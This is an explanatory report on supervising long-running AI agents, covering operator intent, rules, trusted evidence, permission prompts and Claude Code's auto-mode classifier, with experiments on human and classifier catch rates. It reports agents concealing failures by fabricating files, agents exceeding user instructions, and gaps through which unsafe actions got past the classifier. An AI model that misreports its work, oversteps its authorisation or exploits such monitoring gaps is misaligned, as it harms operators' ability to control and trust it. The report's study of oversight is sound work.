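# How people supervise long-running AI agents by setting goals, rules and trusted evidence

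## What an operator gives an agent, and what supervision means

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools over many steps to take actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Some agents now work for hours or weeks at a time. The operator, the person who sets an agent to work, is responsible for all of the work despite doing little of it. Supervision means stating the goal, setting limits, deciding which information the agent may rely on, stepping in when the work goes wrong and checking the result.

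Definitions of an agent vary, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a workable definition in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, which describes an agent as a model that directs its own steps and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until the task ends or it needs a person.

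The word "operator" is easier to misread, because AI companies also use it for their business customers. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith use it for those who build products on Anthropic's models, as distinct from end users. For supervision, the relevant sense is the older one from control rooms, where the operator is the person minding the machine.

### One night's work on a customer database

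Suppose a wholesaler keeps 100,000 customer records, many of them duplicates or out of date. At six in the evening, the sales manager tells an agent to clean up the database, gives it access and goes home. The job is ordinary but carries some risk. IMDA uses updating a customer database as an example of an ability that can be both useful and harmful.

The instruction leaves out the intent, meaning what the manager wants achieved and in what order of priority. If the list is for sending Monday's invoices to the right people, merging two different customers is a serious error and leaving a duplicate is a small one. For a catalogue mailing, every duplicate wastes postage, while a wrong merge means only that one customer gets no catalogue. An agent that isn't told the purpose may produce the shortest list it can, which will look clean even if some of the merges are wrong.

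Schneider's 2020 dissertation for the US Air Force's graduate school, *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, found that research on intent had dealt mostly with what an operator means to do and very little with how the operator wants it done. Schneider expresses the "how" as a ranked set of quality goals plus a list of constraints. For the wholesaler, correct billing addresses might rank above completeness, and completeness above speed. The ranking can change with the situation, so the method also records which situations change it. In a study of people controlling simulated remotely piloted aircraft, an existing ranking algorithm estimated the operators' priorities with what Schneider calls "heuristically acceptable accuracy". This modest success depended on data about operators at work. An agent working alone on a database at midnight has no such data,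 so the manager should write the priorities down.

Rules are standing instructions that apply whatever the goal, such as to archive records but never delete them, to send nothing to customers, and to leave alone any account in a legal dispute. Without them, the agent might sensibly pursue its goal by deleting every account that has been silent for three years, including some that the company must keep for the tax authorities. Anthropic gives a milder example, in which an agent files a hotel receipt and the expense system flags the charge for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap or of what other rules might apply, so it might pause to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy. The flag alerts the agent to the missing rule in that case, but a database with ordinary permissions will usually carry out an unwise deletion without flagging it.

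Askell and Carlsmith say that rules make behaviour more predictable and breaches easier to spot, but often fail to cover situations nobody foresaw. They generally prefer to cultivate good judgement in the model, and think firm rules make most sense where errors would have severe consequences. By that test, deletion needs a rule, but the agent can decide how to format telephone numbers. The manager can also enforce the rule by giving the agent an account without permission to delete.

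Writing good rules takes knowledge of the trade more than knowledge of computers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) treats an accountant who has never used Python as an expert if they can tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and can spot the unusual case the script mishandles at the end of the month.

The operator also gives the agent trusted evidence, which is the data, documents and tests the agent may rely on. For example, the billing system and an old trade-fair spreadsheet may give different addresses for the same customer. If the manager has not said which one counts, the agent may use the spreadsheet because somebody saved it last week. The manager could also supply a test, such as 500 pairs of records that staff have already sorted by hand into "same customer" and "different customers". Otherwise the agent will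 have to write its own test, which it will probably pass even if it matches records incorrectly.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why such a pass proves little. A test that comes from the same process as the work inherits the same assumptions about what the work should do. Ghanem writes about software security, but the arithmetic applies to any work and any check on it. Let *b* be the chance that the worker makes an error on a given case, and *t* the chance that the checker misses that error. The share of all cases in which an error gets through is then

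P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over all cases and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two chances rise and fall together. People who multiply the two averages and stop there are assuming that the covariance is zero.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 90% of the wholesaler's records are easy and 10% are hard, and the agent makes errors on 1% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. A checker that misses 10% of the errors in both groups lets about 490 through per 100,000 records. If the checker instead shares the agent's weaknesses, it might miss 1% of the errors in easy records and 91% of those in hard ones. Its average miss rate across all records is still 10%, but about 3,650 errors get through.

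Ghanem cites studies that found correlated failures among programs written by different models, but treats the wider claim, that models which build, defend and test software all fail together, as a hypothesis. Mechanical checks avoid shared blind spots within the range of what they can test. For example, a short script can confirm that every invoice still belongs to exactly one customer without relying on the agent's assumptions about names and addresses. But neither the script nor a second model can settle whether two branches of one firm should count as one customer. That is a question of intent, which on Ghanem's account only the owner of the requirement can decide.

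### In the loop and on the loop

Ghanem observes that many disputes about human oversight are about which of two arrangements people mean. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop sets limits in advance, watches the agent act within them, and can veto an action or halt the run.

The wholesaler's job shows why the first arrangement does not work for long runs. If the agent proposes 8,000 merges and the manager spends ten seconds on each, approval takes about 22 hours. The manager would also pay less attention to the last thousand than to the first, an effect known as approval fatigue. But a manager who is asleep is not on the loop either, because they cannot veto anything. Ghanem calls this being out of the loop, meaning that the agent acts and people learn of it afterwards or not at all.

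Ghanem would allow this only if actions can be undone automatically and quickly, a mistake would do little harm, a check independent of the agent exists, and outsiders have little chance to tamper with what the agent reads. Reversibility matters most because it "converts an error into a cost". If the agent works on a copy of the database, its changes take effect only when the manager puts the copy into use. Preventing tampering by outsiders is harder because customers type some of the fields themselves.

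IMDA sets out four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or approves nothing but may audit the work afterwards. One run can combine these arrangements. The wholesaler's agent could merge records all night without asking, log each merge, and hold every proposed deletion for approval in the morning.

Ghanem also divides the human side into three jobs. An operator approves or performs individual actions, a supervisor sets the limits and watches, and an accountable owner decides what the system is for and answers for the outcome. A bank might employ a different person for each job, but the sales manager does all three, as do most people who use agents today.

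### The moments at which a person can act

An agent is easiest to correct before it starts work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Plan Mode shows users the agent's whole plan, which they can edit before approving. Anthropic finds that users mostly want to judge the overall strategy rather than each step. An agent may depart from its plan, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

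Once the run has started, the operator can act at checkpoints, which are points set in advance where the agent stops and waits. IMDA recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. For example, forty merges involving the same surname are easier to assess in one list than one at a time through the night. Checkpoints can also cause delays, since an agent that reaches one at eleven at night may sit idle until eight the next morning.

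The operator can also interrupt the agent without waiting for a checkpoint, either to stop it or to redirect it by changing its goal, method, tools or framing of the problem. But someone first has to notice that something is wrong, and what the agent has already done remains in place unless someone can reverse it.

After the run, the operator can inspect the result, undo parts of it and improve the instructions for next time. The agent's own summary is a poor place to start the inspection. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on agents that concealed failures by fabricating files or by substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. They advise comparing the agent's account with the raw log of its actions. They also suggest planting known errors in the output to test whether the reviewer catches them.

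### What earlier automation taught

Engineers used this division of labour long before language models existed. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes systems in which a person directs a computer, and the computer handles the fast, detailed control of a process. The paper gives the human supervisor six jobs: to plan, to teach the machine by giving it commands, to monitor it, to discover when it has failed or finished, to intervene, and to learn from experience. A sales manager supervising an agent has the same six jobs. But the paper describes the lower-level machines as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots", whereas nobody closely watches the agent when it runs overnight.

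Close watching is hard even for people who try. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that a designer who automates whatever can be automated leaves the human with an arbitrary set of leftover tasks, chiefly monitoring and taking over in a crisis, and people do both badly. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so an expert who has spent a year monitoring may no longer be an expert when the automation fails and the task is unusually difficult. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

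Bainbridge was writing about process plants and flight decks, where a fault may leave seconds to act. The wholesaler is in an easier position because pausing an agent usually causes little disruption, and Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive. Her warning about hidden failure applies more directly to agents. An automatic controller can mask a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An agent that works around each error can hide a fault in much the same way.

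Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this account experimentally in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored knowledge, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is going on and what it means, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They concluded that awareness most likely fell because people shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it, and that the amount of control people kept made a large difference. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) later explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved.

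Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from chatbots, older kinds of automation and users' own reports. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. The reply is persuasive, but it does not show how quickly or how far skills decline in people who supervise agents. Supervision can also suffer without any loss of skill, through automation bias, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, describes as the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. Twenty good nights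 with the database give the manager reason to trust the agent, but may also lead the manager to check its work less closely on the twenty-first.

To judge how well someone supervised a long run, it helps to ask what intent, rules and trusted evidence the operator supplied, who or what checked the work and against what, how and when the operator intervened, and how much human time the run took. The sales manager might answer that they wrote a page of priorities and rules, a script checked the work against 500 hand-sorted pairs, they made one decision about deletions at eight in the morning, and they spent three hours in all. The time a run takes from its operator also affects fan-out, the number of agents that one person can supervise at once.

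## Approving each action: permission prompts in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve individual actions by default, and Anthropic still offers this arrangement as Manual mode. The agent can read files freely, but before most actions that would edit a file, run a command or reach the network, it stops and shows a permission prompt, a request for approval of that one action. The user reads the proposed command and approves it, refuses it, or tells Claude Code not to ask again about commands of that kind. Other products work similarly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most of the 15 systems it compared ask for approval one command or call at a time.

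A permission prompt protects users only if they can tell what the command will do, and the wording often doesn't show this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle people's files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Of the study's 290 reports, 31 involved uninformative prompts like this one, and 80 involved users who had let the agent take every action without asking them.

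Prompts are also frequent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 practitioners who answered the paper's survey questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

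Many users had stopped answering prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users in June had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without an automated check, these users would often have had no check on what the agent did.

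### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, an automated reviewer, which is a model that checks another model's actions, handles approvals instead of a person. Anthropic released it in March 2026, made it the default for individual and team subscriptions in August, and has since extended it to interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. Claude Code first checks the command against the user's standing permission rules. If none applies, it allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually reverse. Deleting branches from a shared server is neither, so the command goes to the reviewer, which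 Anthropic calls a classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot argue for approval, and removes the tool output so that hostile text in a file cannot reach the classifier directly. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised this specific action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. It blocks the deletion because the user never mentioned the shared server and the deletion is hard to reverse.

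The version of this check that Anthropic tested in March had two stages. The first was a quick yes-or-no filter, instructed to err towards blocking, which wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. A slower second stage rechecked whatever the filter had stopped, which cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

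When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the operator approves the prompted action, so an agent that reaches either limit at midnight may wait until morning. In runs set up with nobody to prompt, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working.

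Users now do their part at the start of the run. They can name trusted servers and code repositories, add things the agent must never do, and list actions that always need a person's approval. The classifier also enforces limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but Anthropic warns that these can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, and recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold. With these limits in place, the user is on the loop. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

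### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To justify the new default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

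The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped only six that it had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the person and the classifier approved it, they would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That catch rate is 76 percentage points higher than the person's alone and 0.6 points higher than the classifier's 89.0%.

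The person adds even less to the classifier than the 13.6% catch rate suggests. People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an expected rate of 9.5% for commands getting past both reviewers. The actual rate was 10.4%, so the covariance in Ghanem's formula for escaped errors was positive. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked more innocent to people.

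People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop suggests approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why people let through more than four in five of the early commands.

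### How far the result carries

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The bigger concerns are that Anthropic was judging its own product and that it used clearly dangerous commands, which are what it designed the classifier to block. It does not report how many different commands it used, or how many safe ones the classifier stopped in the same sessions. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March makes it unlikely that the classifier did well just by refusing too much, although that figure also comes from Anthropic and from its own employees' work.

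Outside researchers have tested the classifier on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions that followed, partly because some changes were made through file edits that the classifier does not review. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous cases on purpose, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it does show how much a catch rate depends on the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases for two weeks, and its findings helped Anthropic cut the miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of them while improving the classifier, but the classifier also improved on a set that Apollo withheld.

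The human side of the comparison has a weakness too, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and not on their own code. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have approved the dangerous command because they reasoned, correctly, that nothing of value could break. A developer responsible for an employer's live database might well do better than 13.6%, though the experiment cannot show by how much. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful.

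The rarity of threats probably matters too. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were being tested. On average, they caught two-thirds of the threats. The players and commands differed from Anthropic's, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to rarity, but its direction fits what Bainbridge reported about watching for rare events.

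People also did better when the prompts used plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. This was an easier test than spotting one destructive command among dozens, because the excess actions were common, the session was short, and many of the choices were matters of taste. The 13.6% figure therefore applies to long runs of technical requests in which danger is rare, as when supervising a coding agent, rather than to human attention in general.

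### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for harm from 0 to 10, where 7 represents damage such as deleting rows from a live company database, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

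These are shares of flagged sessions, so a difference in how often the safety systems flag each mode could produce the gap by itself. Suppose each mode led to ten seriously harmful sessions per 100,000, and the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions per 100,000 in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates needed to check this.

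Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional that spring. Anthropic's user guide, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends Manual mode for sensitive work. If users were already choosing it for such work in May, the manual sessions would have included more work on live systems, where the same mistake does more damage. The bias could also run the other way if people gave auto mode their largest jobs. The production figures are consistent with the experiment, but this self-selection prevents them from confirming it.

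### Rejecting plans and approving commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but the same users reject 39% of the plans it presents before it starts work. Neither figure measures how well they judge. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, that reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users may also reject a plan without having spotted a danger, because the option is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets them say what should change. Anthropic did not test users by planting bad plans and counting how many they caught.

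Even so, the contrast suggests that people have more to contribute when they look at a plan. A plan describes a whole approach, which the user can compare with what they want. The wholesaler's sales manager can see at once that merging customers by surname is a bad idea. Once that idea has become 8,000 separate merge commands, each one looks much like the last, and refusing one leaves the approach in place. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

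The time prompts take strengthens the argument. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve or refuse each of the 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds per action. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, as before, and Anthropic's experimental results hold, a person reviewing alongside the classifier would stop about one extra dangerous command in every 175. To stop that one command, the person would have to read about 175,000 prompts, which would take nearly 400 hours. In the same time, they could review more than 4,000 plans at five minutes each.

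A common compromise is to let a model handle routine actions and send people only the doubtful ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument for escalating only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and describes products that let people review a plan or modify a proposed action. But Yan found that fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. For one group of participants, a model let eight actions through and referred ten, including all seven that went beyond the request. They approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. Both groups read the same neutral descriptions, so giving a clear reason for each referral might have helped.

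Asking people to write rules in advance did not solve the problem either. Another group could set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Choosing "ask" may have felt cautious, but it only postponed the decision to a moment when the participants were inclined to agree.

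### When to keep reviewing by hand

All these averages include people who approve prompts without reading them, but the case for manual review is about people who do read them. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Its August announcement still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. If an organisation has applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, terminal sessions start in Manual mode unless another setting overrides this.

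The classifier's mistakes support this advice. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. A stranger reading the conversation could make the same mistake, but the user knows what they meant and could clarify it if prompted.

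A user can leave auto mode on and write a rule that requires a person to review certain actions, such as every deployment. Such prompts would be rarer and would concern the actions that people say they watch most closely. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. The catch rate in Anthropic's experiment fell from 17% to 5%, which is a reason to keep prompts few. But even 17% is a poor catch rate when a live database is at risk, so a person reviewing those actions needs time to investigate and better information than the text of a command.

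*Shall We Approve?* (2026) shows what that information could look like. It describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One deployed a project but also overwrote part of its source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. The proposed system first runs a command in an isolated environment and reports what changed. In both cases, the report gave enough evidence to block the command. A typical report is under a kilobyte, short enough for a person to read before approving a change to a live system.

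Any method of reviewing actions leaves some risk. In a blog post about the experiment, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it missed 11% of dangerous commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate tests against hidden malicious instructions, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

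## Setting goals and stepping in: evidence from coding-agent sessions

Users who stop approving individual actions can still direct a coding agent by writing instructions before each stretch of work and by interrupting the agent as it works. The largest body of evidence on both comes from Claude Code's usage records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to connect their software to Claude. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' sessions, so they had a Claude model sort the sessions into categories.

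### How long an agent works before it stops

The study measures Claude Code's work in turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed over several months. But the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

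The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models cannot be the whole explanation, and suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it bigger jobs. The threshold then fell slightly, to about 42 minutes when the study came out in February. The number of users had doubled since January, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Turn length is also a rough measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn.

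These figures also predate auto mode, which allows much longer stretches of uninterrupted work. More recently, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers for *Atlas*, all of whom use coding agents daily or almost daily. The interviewees reported runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours, and most needed at least an hour afterwards to make sense of the results. The sample is too small and too skewed toward heavy users to show how common the longest runs are.

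### Why approvals and interruptions rise together

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

The two figures are compatible because approving actions and interrupting are both ways to supervise an agent. A user who approves each action can object at every step, and so has little need to interrupt. Once the prompts are off, interrupting is the only way to correct the agent before it finishes. Anthropic therefore sees a change in how people supervise, from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in. It suggests that experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in.

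Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that need more human input. More interruptions would then reflect more trouble rather than closer attention. Some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users discovering the setting, since manual approval was the default.

Longer turns could produce the same pattern with no change in either attention or difficulty. Suppose that each action has the same small chance *p* of giving the user a reason to interrupt. The chance of an interruption during a turn of *n* actions is then

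P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.5%, users interrupt 4.9% of turns that would run to 10 actions and 9.1% of those that would run to 19. A user who lets the agent take almost twice as many actions per turn would interrupt almost twice the share of turns, while reacting to each action as before. Comparing interruptions per action instead of per turn would help separate this effect from the others.

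The users at the two ends of the curve may also have differed from the start. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Many people who tried the agent and disliked it would never have got that far, and their absence could explain some of the apparent growth in trust.

Users also interrupted for a mix of reasons. In about 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5%, the user changed the requirements partway through. In another 14%, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, so these interruptions are weak evidence of whether anyone was watching for mistakes.

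Usage records also don't show when a user should have interrupted but didn't. Ordinary sessions have no known correct response to compare with the user's, as there was for the planted command in Anthropic's permission experiment. Interrupting 9% of turns would be excellent supervision if 10% needed it, but poor supervision if 30% did.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions can therefore become rarer as agents improve, even if experienced users interrupt a larger share of turns than new ones. On the public API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by the agent) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that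 classified the calls sometimes misclassified them as having human involvement. Involvement may be lower on complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### Who decides what to do, and who decides how

People give most of their direction in the instructions, before the agent starts work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). The model then judged whether the person or the agent had made each one.

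On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the wholesaler's case, the sales manager would decide that billing addresses matter most, and the agent would decide how to compare two spellings of a street name. But these averages count all decisions equally, and one choice about what counts as finished can matter more than fifty choices about which file to use. So the 30% of planning decisions made by the agent may include some that the operator would most want to make.

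A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent. The agent took about eight actions per turn when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions themselves, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Agents worked unsupervised for longer stretches when people left the planning to them, though the figures don't show which led to the other.

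### What the operator's knowledge adds

The same study rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model based its rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user usually corrected the agent or the other way around. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

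Anthropic's strictest measure counted a session as successful only if the user was judged to have achieved their aim and there was at least one piece of hard evidence for it, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the task. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into errors, failed tests or repeated attempts, novices gave up with nothing written in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

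Most of the benefit came from moving beyond novice level, and going from intermediate to expert added little. Occupation mattered less than grasp of the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. These figures are a reason for a company to choose an agent supervisor with a working knowledge of the subject over a programmer who lacks it.

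The raw figures overstate how much more an expert gets out of each prompt. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions and a novice's to five, a difference of 140%. After Anthropic accounted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from experts doing different work or using different models.

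The success rates also come from comparisons between similar sessions, but a model inferred both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. Comparing similar sessions can't remove this weakness. Instructions may look precise because they worked the first time, and a user who keeps having to be corrected may look like a novice because the task was hard. Passing tests and saved code make the success rating less subjective, but nobody randomly assigned experts and novices to the same task or checked whether people later used the code. The study also excludes sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so its findings may not hold for an agent that works alone overnight.

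### The difficulty of stating intent

People who know a subject well may still struggle to write down what they want. Anthropic (2025), in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One described a "cold start problem" in which the agent lacked much of what they knew about how their team's code worked. They found it easier to do the job themselves than to perfect a prompt conveying that knowledge. Staff also tended to keep decisions that depended on taste or on knowledge of the organisation, which are hard to reduce to instructions.

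Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people handle this problem on longer jobs in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*. They asked 16 professionals to describe a project that would take a few months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. Participants had 20 minutes for each version, and the order varied between them. The versions for AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for those written for people.

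In the version for a colleague, participants explained why the project mattered and left the route open, which the researchers compare to handing over a compass. In the version for an AI system, they laid "railway tracks". All 16 prescribed what the system should produce, in some cases down to a template or a sample dialogue. Half listed the sources it should use, and many told it when to stop and report. One participant, planning a home renovation, named the city departments the AI system should consult. He would not have done this for a person, because he would only have hired someone who already knew where to look.

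Participants said they wrote this way mainly because they expected an AI system to follow instructions literally and miss their purpose, and to keep going when unsure. One software engineer worried that an AI system told simply to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise that the project needed something simple. Another participant demanded daily reports but added that the system should otherwise explore as widely as it saw fit, a permission nobody felt the need to give a human colleague.

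The study records what people believe AI systems need, which may differ from what works. All the participants were early adopters from the researchers' own institution, the models they had in mind are now out of date, and no system carried out any of the projects. Like rules, detailed instructions also miss whatever their author did not foresee, and several participants admitted that people often start without knowing clearly what they want.

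Petridis and colleagues suggest letting people react to something concrete instead. An agent could produce a rough draft of the result, or do a small version of the whole job before starting the real one. The wholesaler's agent might clean 200 records and show the manager the results. The manager may never have thought to write a rule about married couples who share an account, but would notice at once if the agent had merged them. The researchers have not yet tested either idea.

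### Whether agents ask or assume

An agent can also ask questions to find out what the user wants but hasn't said. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps, using 100 tasks based on real software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The coding agent received an incomplete request and could ask a second model any number of questions. This second model played the client and had the full requirements, and a third model checked its answers. The agent then built the software with no further contact, and succeeded only if the software passed every acceptance test.

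Two of the models also attempted the tasks without asking anything, and again with the complete requirements from the start.

| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, then questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements at the start | 75% | 71% |

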